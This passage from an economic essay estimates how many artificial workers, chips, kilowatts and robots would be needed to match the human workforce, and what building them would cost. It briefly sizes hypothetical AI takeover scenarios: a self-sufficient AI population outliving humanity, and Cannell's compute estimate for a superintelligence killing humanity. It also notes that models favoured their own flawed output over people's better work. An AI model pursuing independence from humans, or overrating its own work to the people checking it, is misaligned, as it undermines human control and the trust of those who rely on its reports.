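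They were arguing about how much thinking it would take to defeat humanity, and that amount might not be enough to run its economy. Cannell's figure of 10 billion is also larger than the whole human population, and most people are not working at any given moment. The figure is about 12 times too high as an estimate of the labour in today's economy.

The commenter is right that coordination matters for an economy, and the time-use figures put a rough limit on its effect. Trade, finance, law and government take up 37 of the 158 minutes. If artificial workers needed none of that, the fleet would fall from 860 million to about 660 million. Much coordination also happens inside companies, where it is counted as part of whatever the company makes. If half of the remaining work consisted of meetings, emails and waiting for approval, and machines needed none of it, the fleet would still number about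 330 million.

Reducing the number of artificial workers to 10 million would require machines to eliminate almost 99 per cent of the work. Better coordination alone can't do that, because someone still has to lay bricks and bathe patients. Much better technology might, but the economy would then do today's work very differently. For the present economy, a better starting estimate is one artificial worker for each full-time human job, adjusted for hours.

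### The smallest population that could sustain itself

An AI population that only had to keep itself going could be much smaller. In January 2026 Cotra defined a "self-sufficient AI" population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and industry, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. She thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

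To keep running on hardware like today's, such a population would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips, and to replace worn-out parts. It could grow at first by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Eventually it would need more hardware, which would mean mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building new data centres and power plants. Over a longer period it would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and protect itself against disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

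Lee thinks this is much further off. In the Asterisk interview he gave a median of 50 years, a chance of less than 10 per cent within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. His main reason is that robots lack the dexterity of human hands and the durability of human bodies. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is a poor replacement for a person who can work for 30 years. He also said that small delivery robots he had seen working well on a university campus six years earlier were still not widespread.

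Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies will have good reason to train AI systems on this kind of knowledge, and that more capable systems might work it out by experiment. She may be right about chip plants, where the profits are large, but it is less clear who would pay to record how to repair one particular pump at a small mine.

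The number of workers needed is as uncertain as the date. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed, but neither had calculated the figure. Cotra said she wanted somebody to map the whole chain of production and record which tasks people do and which machines do, so that the number of people needed could be tracked as it fell.

A map like that would be hard to draw, because the supply chain has no obvious end. A chip plant needs chemicals, the chemical works needs valves, and the valve maker needs steel and lorries. Clara Collier, who conducted the interview, said she could not easily separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. The work is also scattered. Lee pointed out that if a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do whatever the machines can't.

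We also cannot calculate how many artificial workers an economy would need from the share of tasks that machines already do. Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter Cotra edits, gives the example of farming. Removing farm machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90 per cent, but removing the people would cut them by 100 per cent, because nobody would be left to operate the machines. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can first produce anything at all in a sector without people. Before that point, even a few missing workers can stop production.

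The time-use data give only a rough sense of scale. According to Fajzel and colleagues, people spend about 780 million hours a day extracting materials and supplying energy, equivalent to about 137 million full-time employees. Most of this work supplies things other than AI, and some of it is gathering firewood. But the figure leaves out everyone who makes chips, builds power plants or drives lorries. Tens of millions of full-time workers is therefore a reasonable estimate for today's AI systems, though it is little more than a guess.

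If between 20 and 90 million people sustain today's AI industry, 5 to 20 million artificial workers could supply the same hours by running non-stop. This is far fewer than the 860 million needed to match the human workforce, because a self-sufficient artificial population has no humans to feed, teach or nurse. That population would have to grow with the number of systems it supported, since the people who sustain today's AI industry could not build and maintain the hardware for 860 million artificial workers without a great deal of help.

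### Why the number could exceed the human workforce

Machines make mistakes, so some artificial workers may have to check the others. One extra checker for every four workers would increase the fleet from 860 million to about 1.1 billion. This counts only checking beyond what is done now, since today's workforce already includes auditors, inspectors and managers. If half of all attempts failed, and checking each attempt took as long as making it, each finished job would take four times as much work on average. The fleet would then need 3.4 billion artificial workers, nearly as many as the number of people working today, even with each one running around the clock.

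Cheap labour would also make new work worth doing. A family that can't afford a tutor today might want one for each child if the price fell far enough. Some of the extra demand already exists as unpaid work. Cooking, serving and washing up take about 54 minutes a day per person, and cleaning and tidying at home take about 40. Paid staff do only a few minutes of this. Handing the remaining 85 minutes or so to artificial workers would take about 470 million more of them, bringing the total to 1.3 billion. The additional 470 million doesn't include any for childcare.

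Comparisons between countries suggest that when technology saves people time, they spend only part of it on other work. Across the range from poor to rich countries, time spent growing and collecting food falls by about 1.2 hours a day per head, while time spent on leisure, socialising and meals rises by about 1.5 hours. Time spent on infrastructure rises by 0.1 hours, and time spent on trade, finance and government rises by 0.4, though some of that is people doing their own shopping. These figures compare different countries at one time, so they don't show how any one country changed as it grew richer. They are also a weak guide to how much machines would work. People stop working partly because they want free time, whereas a machine's owner would keep it working for as long as the work paid.

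Demand could grow much further if, as Lee expects, companies automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire people for the rest and then expand production. At today's output, the remaining 1 to 5 per cent would be full-time work for 36 to 180 million people. But output could grow until all 3.6 billion people in work today were doing only the part that machines couldn't. If that part was 5 per cent, the economy would do 20 times as much work as it does now, and machines would supply 19 times today's human labour. That would take 16 billion artificial workers running non-stop. At 1 per cent, it would take 85 billion. These figures are ceilings, because the world would probably run short of materials, energy or customers long before it had that many artificial workers.

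The human workforce is also still growing, particularly where pay is lowest. Lennon reported that the ILO projects job growth of 3.1 per cent in low-income countries in 2026, compared with 0.5 per cent in upper-middle-income ones. However, many of the low-paid jobs may not be worth automating.

The best central estimate for a fleet that does today's paid work is 860 million machines. A cautious estimate, which allows for idle machines or a lot of checking, is 3.6 billion. The counts below already assume machines that run around the clock, except in the first row and for the half of the work tied to normal hours, so dividing them by 4.2 again would count the longer hours twice.

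| Assumption | Artificial workers needed |
|---|---|
| One for each human worker, 40 hours a week | 3.6 billion |
| Running 168 hours a week | 860 million |
| Running 168 hours a week, less the time people spend on breaks | 800 million |
| Half the work tied to a 40-hour week, half at any hour | 2.2 billion |
| Desk work only | 240 million (140 to 390 million) |
| The whole world farms as rich countries do | 650 million |
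| One extra checker for every four artificial workers | 1.1 billion |
| Half of attempts fail, and checking takes as long as the work | 3.4 billion |
| Paid work plus unpaid cooking and cleaning | 1.3 billion |
| Everyone stays in work and does the last 5 per cent of each job | 16 billion |
| Everyone stays in work and does the last 1 per cent of each job | 85 billion |
| An AI population that sustains only itself, at about today's size | 5 to 20 million (a guess) |

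## How many artificial workers today's chips can run

Today's AI chips could probably run around 100 million artificial workers on a model as good as GPT-5. That is a little over a tenth of the 860 million needed to match the hours of today's paid workforce. Published counts range from 200 workers to 1.9 billion. Each is calculated by dividing a stock of hardware by the amount one worker needs, but the chips, models and definitions of a worker differ.

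### Early counts

In 2016, Grace estimated that the world's computers could run 200 minds by dividing their total computing power by the median estimate of the brain's. Using Carlsmith's later figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain would have given 200,000 minds on the same hardware.

As language models improved, forecasters turned to the narrower question of how many copies of a model could run on the computers that had trained it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made this estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. He assumed that training had taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which requires hardware that delivers 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. GPT-4 used about 10^12 FLOP per token, so the same hardware could generate 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed that each copy would generate 10 tokens a second, which gives 300,000 copies.

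He expected the number of copies that the training hardware could run to grow tenfold with each generation. If a model has 10 times as many parameters and is trained on 10 times as much data, training it takes 100 times as much computing, but running it takes only 10 times as much per token. On that pattern, the hardware that trained GPT-6 could run 30 million copies of it.

A copy may do more or less work than one human worker. Epoch AI's median digital worker processes 94 tokens a second, and at that rate GPT-4's training hardware would have supported only 32,000 workers. At Carlsmith's figure for the brain, it would have run 3,000 brains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in October 2024 that by about 2027 a training cluster could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would amount to at least tens of millions of artificial workers.

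All the world's AI chips are a better starting point for estimating the size of the whole artificial workforce than the training hardware alone, which leaves out most of them. A company whose systems could do any remote job would earn so much from each chip that it could outbid almost every other customer for cloud computing. If two companies had such systems, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run artificial workers whichever company won. Counting only the training hardware makes sense if the developer keeps the model on its own machines, perhaps because a government requires it for security.

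### Chips for 1 per cent of knowledge workers

*Compute as People*, an essay about the chips that existed at the end of 2024, started from Epoch AI's estimate that NVIDIA's chips were equivalent to 4 million H100s. It treated that figure as the world total because NVIDIA had about 90 per cent of the market.

The essay used METR's software tasks to estimate how much work one chip could do. On tasks that the models could already do, about $80 of model use replaced 13 hours of skilled human work, or roughly $6 per hour of work replaced. Amazon's cloud service charged about twice that to run an H100 for an hour, so one chip seemed to do an hour of expert work in half an hour. At that rate, the world's chips could do the work of 8 million people, or 0.8 per cent of the roughly 1 billion knowledge workers, which the essay rounds to 1 per cent.

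This estimate depends on prices, which are a poor guide to how much hardware a job uses. If an H100 cost $3 an hour, the same $6 would pay for two hours on a chip, and the world's chips could replace only 2 million people. The essay also cites a test of AI research tasks in which eight-hour runs cost $123 each, or about $15 an hour. At Amazon's price, that works out to roughly 3 million workers.

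But the essay also leaves out the hours factor, which would raise the 8 million to 34 million full-time equivalents, or 3.4 per cent of knowledge workers. Its basic finding still holds for 2024. If models had suddenly become able to do all office work, there would have been enough chips for only a few per cent of it.

### The chips that exist now

The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database. The total is an estimate based on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports.

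The number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing capacity, because new chips are so much more powerful than old ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the number of GB200s and GB300s, NVIDIA's newest chips at the time, at 3.4 million. They were about a sixth of all the AI chips shipped but had about 40 per cent of the arithmetic capacity. If each equals 2.5 H100s, the world total was about 21 million H100 equivalents.

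That is around 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, a hundred times Grace's total for all the computers on Earth in 2016, although AI chips do less precise arithmetic than ordinary computers. At Grace's default growth rate of 25 per cent a year, the 2016 total would have grown to less than a tenth of the AI chips' figure by the end of 2025. Her chart also showed growth of 86 per cent a year, which she thought could not plausibly last. AI chips alone have come within a factor of three of that line.

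Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

How much work the chips can do depends heavily on how much input text they have to process. Epoch AI calculated this effect for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. A model first processes the input all at once, which mostly involves arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, which mostly involves reading data from memory.

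Suppose 72 GB200s in one rack handle requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Reading the parameters from memory once per output token takes 868 milliseconds in total, regardless of the number of users, and each user adds half a millisecond of reading. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. The rack can read memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time. Up to about 870 users, memory reading is slower, and each extra user adds little time. Beyond that, arithmetic is slower, and extra users make everyone wait longer without increasing the number of requests the rack completes per second.

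In theory, such a rack could generate more than 600,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI checked its calculation against 111 real test runs, found that the chips fall well short of their specifications, and lowered the figure to 400,000. At that rate, all the GB200s and GB300s together could generate 20 billion tokens a second, or far fewer with longer inputs.

Kimi K2.6 scores about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, so 94 tokens a second is a reasonable allowance for each worker:

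| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Tokens written per second | Artificial workers | Share of the 860 million needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 210 million | 25% |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 64 million | 7% |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 5 million | 0.6% |

The middle row is the best guide, because requests from coding agents average about 25,000 tokens of input. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch AI treated every request as new, but an operator can store an agent's earlier text to avoid processing it again.

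World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so the figure for the end of 2026 should be roughly three times the 64 million. But developers also need chips for training and research. OpenAI used about 44 per cent of its computing power to run models for users in 2025, and if that share applied everywhere, the chips could run about 90 million artificial workers. Older chips would add some more, though they run agents much less efficiently than new ones.

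### The chips shipped from 2025 through 2027

Li and Bye used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300 equivalents that memory could supply, then multiplied the result by the number of agents each chip can run.

The number of agents that today's chips can run depends mainly on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates about 30 to 170 million agents for the most capable models, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the low end at 30 to 60 million. Running non-stop, these agents would supply the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time workers (Stewart gives 720 million for the upper end because of rounding). On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents and supply the hours of 8 billion full-time workers.

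Even the lowest figure exceeds the 100 million or so knowledge workers in the United States. Today's chips could still run only 3 to 20 per cent of the 860 million artificial workers needed worldwide if they used the most capable models, but more than twice the full number if they used DeepSeek V4 Pro. Many of the DeepSeek agents would be idle, however, because only about 240 million of the 860 million workers would do desk work.

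Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that NVIDIA's benchmark ran 57.5 agents per GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gives a rough idea of the hardware behind these figures. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s, and each chip would run one to five agents on the most capable models. If Li and Bye used a different benchmark or speed, the number of chips would change in proportion.

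A total of 33 million GB300s is at least plausible. By arithmetic speed, they equal about 83 million H100s, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected a world total of 100 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2027. It also projected that one leading company would run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human speed on 6 per cent of its computing power, which would equal 50 million artificial workers at human speed.

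An agent may also be slower than a person, which a count of hours doesn't show. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, tests DeepSeek V4 Pro at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second for each agent. If the 1.9 billion agents each wrote 20 tokens a second, they would produce as many tokens as about 400 million of Epoch AI's median workers. At 60 tokens a second, they would match 1.2 billion.

### Why the counts differ

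*Compute as People* gives 8 million artificial workers and Li and Bye give up to 1.9 billion, about 240 times as many. Putting the hardware in the same units shows where the difference comes from:

| Count | Hardware, in H100 equivalents | Workers or agents per H100 equivalent | Running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, world's computers in 2016 | 200,000 | 0.001 | 200 |
| *Compute as People*, end of 2024 | 4 million | 2 | 8 million |
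| Kimi K2.6 on GB200s and GB300s, end of 2025 | 8.5 million | 7.5 | 64 million |
| Li and Bye, most capable models, shipments for 2025–27 | about 83 million | 0.4 to 2 | 30 to 170 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro, shipments for 2025–27 | about 83 million | 23 | 1.9 billion |

Three more years of chip production account for a factor of about 21. The remaining factor of about 11 comes from running more agents on each unit of hardware, which is possible because the model needs little compute and the chips run agents better than you would expect from their arithmetic speed.

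For the most capable models, the entire increase comes from the extra chips. Li and Bye's figures imply at most as many agents per H100 equivalent as *Compute as People* did, and possibly only a fifth as many. The newer models can do much more, but each agent needs a lot of hardware.

The two estimates measure slightly different things. *Compute as People* started from finished tasks, so each of its 8 million workers does as much work as an expert, at least on jobs within the models' abilities. Li and Bye counted sessions, regardless of what each session achieves. Comparing the 8 million with Li and Bye's 700 million full-time employees would also be wrong, because only the larger figure includes the hours factor.

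### How much of this capacity does useful work

Actual use is far below these totals. Anthropic reported that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platforms in August 2026. If they ran non-stop, they would work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees. The chips shipped through 2027 could run 1,000 to 2,000 times as many agents on Fable 5.

The figure of 30,000 excludes agents run by Anthropic's customers, which are probably the majority. At one or two agents per GB300, Anthropic's internal agents would need between 15,000 and 30,000 chips. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so buying that many would cost perhaps a billion dollars. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

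Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated that all providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens a second in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Most of those tokens were input. If one in nine was output, the proportion Epoch AI assumed for Google, the world's models were generating about 560 million tokens a second. That would be the output of 6 million artificial workers if every token were work, but many of the tokens went into search summaries.

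Some employers already use far more tokens than average. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per person per day. That is more than a third of what Epoch's median digital worker uses. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough to buy about 5 million tokens from one of Anthropic's larger models and run nearly two digital workers per engineer.

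If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as these companies do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. In late 2025, the world's GB200s and GB300s could supply only 500 million a second with very long inputs. A single occupation could have used all the capacity of these chips, the newest in the world, so low average use doesn't mean chips are plentiful.

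Price may hold back demand elsewhere. Li and Bye calculated that if 20 per cent of the computing power in their forecast served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold each year. Li and Bye regard demand as the main uncertainty and say there could be a glut of computing power.

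The revenue range is consistent with 30 to 60 million agents running on Fable 5. If the revenue comes from those agents, each one serving customers would bring in about $440,000 a year, or $50 an hour. The average worker in the world earns about $8 an hour. So at current prices, using an agent on a top model would make sense for an hour of a lawyer's or programmer's work, but not for an hour of most people's work.

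### What a count of hours leaves out

Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee on any task, but some came fairly close. Kelly Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent when graded by hand against that standard, and that two of Anthropic's models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Fable 5.2 and Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's general index, so a count of agents that treated models with similar index scores as interchangeable would miss the 17-point gap between them.

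The models did worse on the research tasks. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. Another Epoch AI test, InnovationEval, measures whether the best models can automate AI research and development. In October 2026 the answer was "not yet", as Stewart put it.

How much work an agent saves depends on what it got wrong, so an agent that scores 82 per cent can't simply be counted as 82 per cent of an employee. If the missing part is a table that somebody can add in five minutes, the agent has saved most of the work. If it chose the wrong question, a person may have to start again, in which case the agent has saved no work.

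In Epoch AI's tests, models favored their own output over better work by people, which makes them unreliable judges of when a job is finished. Unless agents can find each other's mistakes, a company with a million of them also needs enough people to check their work, and the number of those people may limit its output well before the number of chips does.

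## What the whole fleet would cost to build

At today's prices, a fleet of 860 million artificial workers would cost about $35 trillion, or 0.3 years of world output, if each worker needed one kilowatt of data centre capacity. If each needed 10 kilowatts, the fleet would cost 2.9 years of output. Robots for the physical jobs would be an additional cost, and they might cost more than the chips.

Electrical power is a convenient unit for this sum because a data centre's power supply and cooling limit how many chips it can hold, and because the price per kilowatt changes much less between chip generations than the price per chip does.

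### What a kilowatt costs

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, estimated that an AI campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt. That is $41,000 per kilowatt. His worked example is a campus of 200 megawatts:

| Part of the campus | Cost | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $28,000 |
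| Building | $2.2 billion | $11,000 |
| Connection to the power grid | $0.4 billion | $2,000 |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41,000 |

According to Epoch AI, a data centre's "gigawatt" can mean the power used by the chips, by the servers that hold them, by all the computing equipment, or by the whole site, including cooling and lighting. Van Nieuwerburgh means the whole site. He assumes that a site drawing 200 megawatts has 166.7 megawatts left for computing equipment, enough for about 1,170 racks of 72 GB300 chips at 142 kilowatts per rack.

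That makes about 84,000 chips. Each one, with its share of everything else on the campus, costs about $97,000 and uses 2.4 kilowatts of site power. Only 2.0 kilowatts per chip reaches the racks, so applying the $41,000 per kilowatt to that figure would underestimate the cost by a sixth. All the per-kilowatt figures below refer to site power.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus works out at $49 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so the two estimates for equipment power differ by about 12 per cent. They differ more for whole sites, partly because Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other overheads use more of the power.

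The manufacturer Foxconn estimates that data centres using Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation of chips, will cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That covers the site and 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. With 72 chips per rack, the total is around $184,000 per chip. This is nearly twice the figure for a GB300, although the price per kilowatt is only 15 per cent higher.

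The $41,000 is a rough estimate. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh gave a 200-megawatt campus roughly two thousand racks and $5.6 billion of equipment. He calculated the $5.6 billion by assuming that 70 per cent of the capacity held AI chips at $40 million per megawatt. By September he had cut the number of racks to 1,170 but kept the $5.6 billion. His example is also a campus for training models, whereas the fleet would run them. The same racks can do both, but he notes that operators often want to run models close to users, where sites may cost more.

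### From kilowatts to the whole fleet

The cost of building the fleet is the number of artificial workers, times the kilowatts each one needs, times $41,000 per kilowatt. For 3.6 billion workers at one kilowatt each, the cost is $148 trillion, or 1.2 years of world output at $120 trillion a year. If the machines run around the clock, the hours factor of 4.2 cuts the number of workers needed to about 860 million and the cost to $35 trillion.

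| Power per artificial worker | 3.6 billion workers, human hours | 860 million workers, non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kW | $15 trillion (0.12 years of output) | $3.5 trillion (0.03 years) |
| 1 kW | $148 trillion (1.2 years) | $35 trillion (0.3 years) |
| 10 kW | $1,480 trillion (12 years) | $350 trillion (2.9 years) |

The right-hand column is the better guide to computing costs because software can work at any hour. The left-hand column is a cautious estimate that allows for a lot of checking.

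If each worker drew one kilowatt, the non-stop fleet would need about 360 million GB300s. That is 11 times the roughly 33 million that would match the shipments Li and Bye forecast for 2025 through 2027. Those 33 million chips and their sites would cost about $3.2 trillion. Building only the 240 million workers needed for desk work would cost about $10 trillion, or one month of world output.

One kilowatt is a plausible amount for a worker, but nobody has measured the true one. The estimates from earlier sections convert into kilowatts and dollars as follows, with 2.5 H100s counted as one GB300 wherever the original estimate was in FLOP/s:

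| Hardware estimate | Power per worker | Build cost per worker | 860 million workers, in years of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.04 kW | $1,700 | 0.01 |
| Worker on Kimi K2.6 | 0.13 kW | $5,200 | 0.04 |
| Epoch AI's median digital worker | 0.2 kW | $8,000 | 0.06 |
| Byrnes's ceiling for the brain | 0.4 kW | $16,000 | 0.1 |
| Agent on Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 2.4 kW | $49,000 to $97,000 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
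| Carlsmith's central figure for the brain | 4 kW | $160,000 | 1.1 |
| Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 400 kW | $16 million | 115 |
| Grace's median of published estimates | 4,000 kW | $160 million | 1,150 |

None of the existing models in this table can do everything a person does at work, so their costs are for a fleet with the same limits. The brain estimates are for a system that could do any mental job, but nobody knows how to build one.

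More capable language models need more hardware. An agent on Fable 5 uses 30 to 60 times as much power as one on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a system that could replace an office worker needed a still larger model, its cost could approach or exceed Carlsmith's figure. For now, one kilowatt is a fair central assumption. It is just below the range for Fable 5 and within a factor of five of both Epoch AI's median and Carlsmith's central estimate.

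### The hardware that would cost three years of output

Three years of world output is $360 trillion, or $100,000 for each of 3.6 billion workers. At $41,000 per kilowatt, that buys 2.4 kilowatts, almost exactly enough for one GB300 and its share of the site. So the fleet would cost three years of world output if each worker's replacement had its own top chip, which sat idle outside office hours.

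If the machines ran non-stop, the same $360 trillion would allow about $420,000 per worker. That buys 10 kilowatts, or a little over four GB300s.

Fable 5 at one agent per chip would therefore reach three years only if each agent worked a 40-hour week, which would be wasteful. With Carlsmith's central figure, a fleet working non-stop would reach a little over a third of that. It would reach the full three years only if an artificial worker needed about two and a half times as much hardware as Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain. That is well within his range of uncertainty, which extends to a hundred times the central figure.

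### Ten billion brains

Jacob Cannell made a much larger estimate in the comments under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He supposed that the best possible design would need about 10 graphics chips and 10 kilowatts to match one human brain. He thought a superintelligence would need the equivalent of 10 billion brains to kill humanity, which would take 100 billion chips and 100 terawatts.

At $41,000 per kilowatt, Cannell's system would cost $4,100 trillion, or 34 years of world output. That is about 117 times as much as the central example, because his system has roughly 12 times as many brains as the non-stop fleet has workers, and each brain uses 10 times as much power as a worker.

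His hardware would cost 2.9 years of world output for 860 million brains, enough to do today's paid work. Another commenter proposed 10 million brains, which would need 100 gigawatts and cost $4.1 trillion, less than two weeks of world output.

His estimate of 10 kilowatts is more credible than his estimate of 10 billion brains. In a follow-up essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he estimated that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second. He equated this to perhaps 10^16 FLOP/s on ordinary chips, which waste arithmetic on neurons that aren't firing. A high-end chip of the time could do about 10^15 FLOP/s, so matching a brain would take 10 chips. His 10^16 FLOP/s is 10 times Carlsmith's central figure, and the wasted arithmetic could account for the whole difference.

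Other figures in the same essay imply an even higher cost. Cannell put the brain's storage at about 10 terabytes and a chip's memory at 100 gigabytes, so storing one brain would take 100 chips. Reading memory fast enough would also take about 100 chips, since he assumed each chip could perform 10^12 memory operations a second. If memory were the limit, his 10 billion brains would cost about 340 years of output.

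Memory would matter less if the workers were copies of one model, because many copies can share a single set of parameters. It would matter a great deal if each worker stored what it learned on the job in its own parameters, as a person's brain does. A company might then need 100 chips for an AI accountant that stored its knowledge of clients this way, compared with 10 or fewer for one that looked the information up.

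Cannell also calculated what 10 billion brains would need if nanotechnology could improve hardware a millionfold, as he understood Eliezer Yudkowsky to believe. They would need about 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts. A site of that size costs about $4 billion today, roughly half the price of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. That improvement alone would cut the cost of the fleet from 34 years of world output to about 20 minutes of it. Cannell thinks biology is already close to the physical limits and that no such improvement is available.

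### Electricity for the fleet

The world's power stations generate roughly 31,500 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 3.6 terawatts. Running 3.6 billion artificial workers at one kilowatt each would take the same amount, so world generation would have to double. The non-stop fleet would need 0.86 terawatts, about a quarter of current generation. At 10 kilowatts per worker, it would need 8.6 terawatts, or 2.4 times current generation. Cannell's system would need 28 times current generation.

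These figures are for capacity, and data centres rarely use all of it. Epoch AI assumes average utilisation of 71 per cent in its model of a large American data centre. At that rate the central fleet would draw about 0.6 terawatts on average, though a fleet that worked day and night would draw closer to its full capacity.

AI computing currently draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The central fleet would need 10 to 40 times as much, or 860 sites of one gigawatt each. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American data centres to reach one gigawatt during 2026, and found that such sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach that capacity.

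Van Nieuwerburgh's price leaves out most of the cost of that electricity supply. His $2,000 per kilowatt covers substations, transmission lines and the grid connection, but not power stations. That is reasonable for one campus, which buys its electricity from existing stations, but a fleet that used a quarter of the world's electricity would need new ones. At $3,000 per kilowatt of reliable output, they would add 7 per cent to the build cost. Even $10,000 per kilowatt, which would leave room for a good deal of storage, would add only a quarter. The power stations might take a long time to build, but they would still cost far less than the computers.

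One kilowatt is also small compared with what people already use. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Cannell's essay, noted that the brains of everyone in the United States together run on 6.6 gigawatts, while the country's food system consumes about 500. The food system therefore uses 1.5 kilowatts per American, more than the central artificial worker needs. The United States uses about 3,300 gigawatts of energy for all purposes, or 10 kilowatts per person, so one of Cannell's artificial brains would use as much energy as an average American does for everything. Much of the American total is fuel, not electricity, so the comparison is rough.

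### Bodies for physical work

About 620 million of the 860 million artificial workers would need a body. That takes 620 million robots if they work around the clock, or 2.6 billion if they work 40 hours a week.

Unitree, a Chinese company, makes the cheapest humanoid robots on the market. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) reports that the price of its main model, the G1, has fallen from over $50,000 to $27,300 before tax, and to well under $20,000 in some deals. Its earlier H1 cost roughly $90,000. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that a humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000 to manufacture, depending on its sophistication, according to eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?*. Selling prices would have been higher than these manufacturing costs.

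| Price per robot | 620 million robots, non-stop | 2.6 billion robots, 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $12 trillion (0.1 years of output) | $52 trillion (0.4 years) |
| $27,300 | $17 trillion (0.14 years) | $71 trillion (0.6 years) |
| $90,000 | $56 trillion (0.5 years) | $234 trillion (2.0 years) |
| $150,000 | $93 trillion (0.8 years) | $390 trillion (3.3 years) |

At the G1's list price, 2.6 billion robot bodies would cost twice as much as the chips for the whole central fleet. Together they would cost $106 trillion, or 0.9 years of world output. If artificial workers needed only 0.1 kilowatts each, almost all of the total would go to robots rather than computing.

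But the $27,300 G1 cannot yet do a full shift's work. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that the original version could hold two kilograms at arm's length for only a few seconds before it had to cool down. With its arms bent, it could hold two or three kilograms for two or three minutes, but then it probably needed an hour before it could go back to a real job. A robot that works for five minutes in every hour does a twelfth of a shift. Matching 620 million workers who never stop would therefore take 7.4 billion such robots and cost $200 trillion.

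Unitree has since improved the motors and added cooling, and Knuhtsen and colleagues think the G1 is now becoming good enough for some paid work. But they had no data from endurance tests, and they put the number of Unitree robots in labour settings at only a little over 250.

The prices also come from a very small market. Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 that makers would ship 1.4 million humanoids a year by 2035, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). At that rate, making 620 million robots would take more than 400 years.

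Producing hundreds of millions would probably make each robot cheaper. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Unitree earns a gross margin of 67 per cent on the G1, which would mean it costs about $9,000 to make. But a robot strong and dexterous enough to replace a builder or a nurse would need better hands and motors, and might cost several times as much.

### Which input matters most

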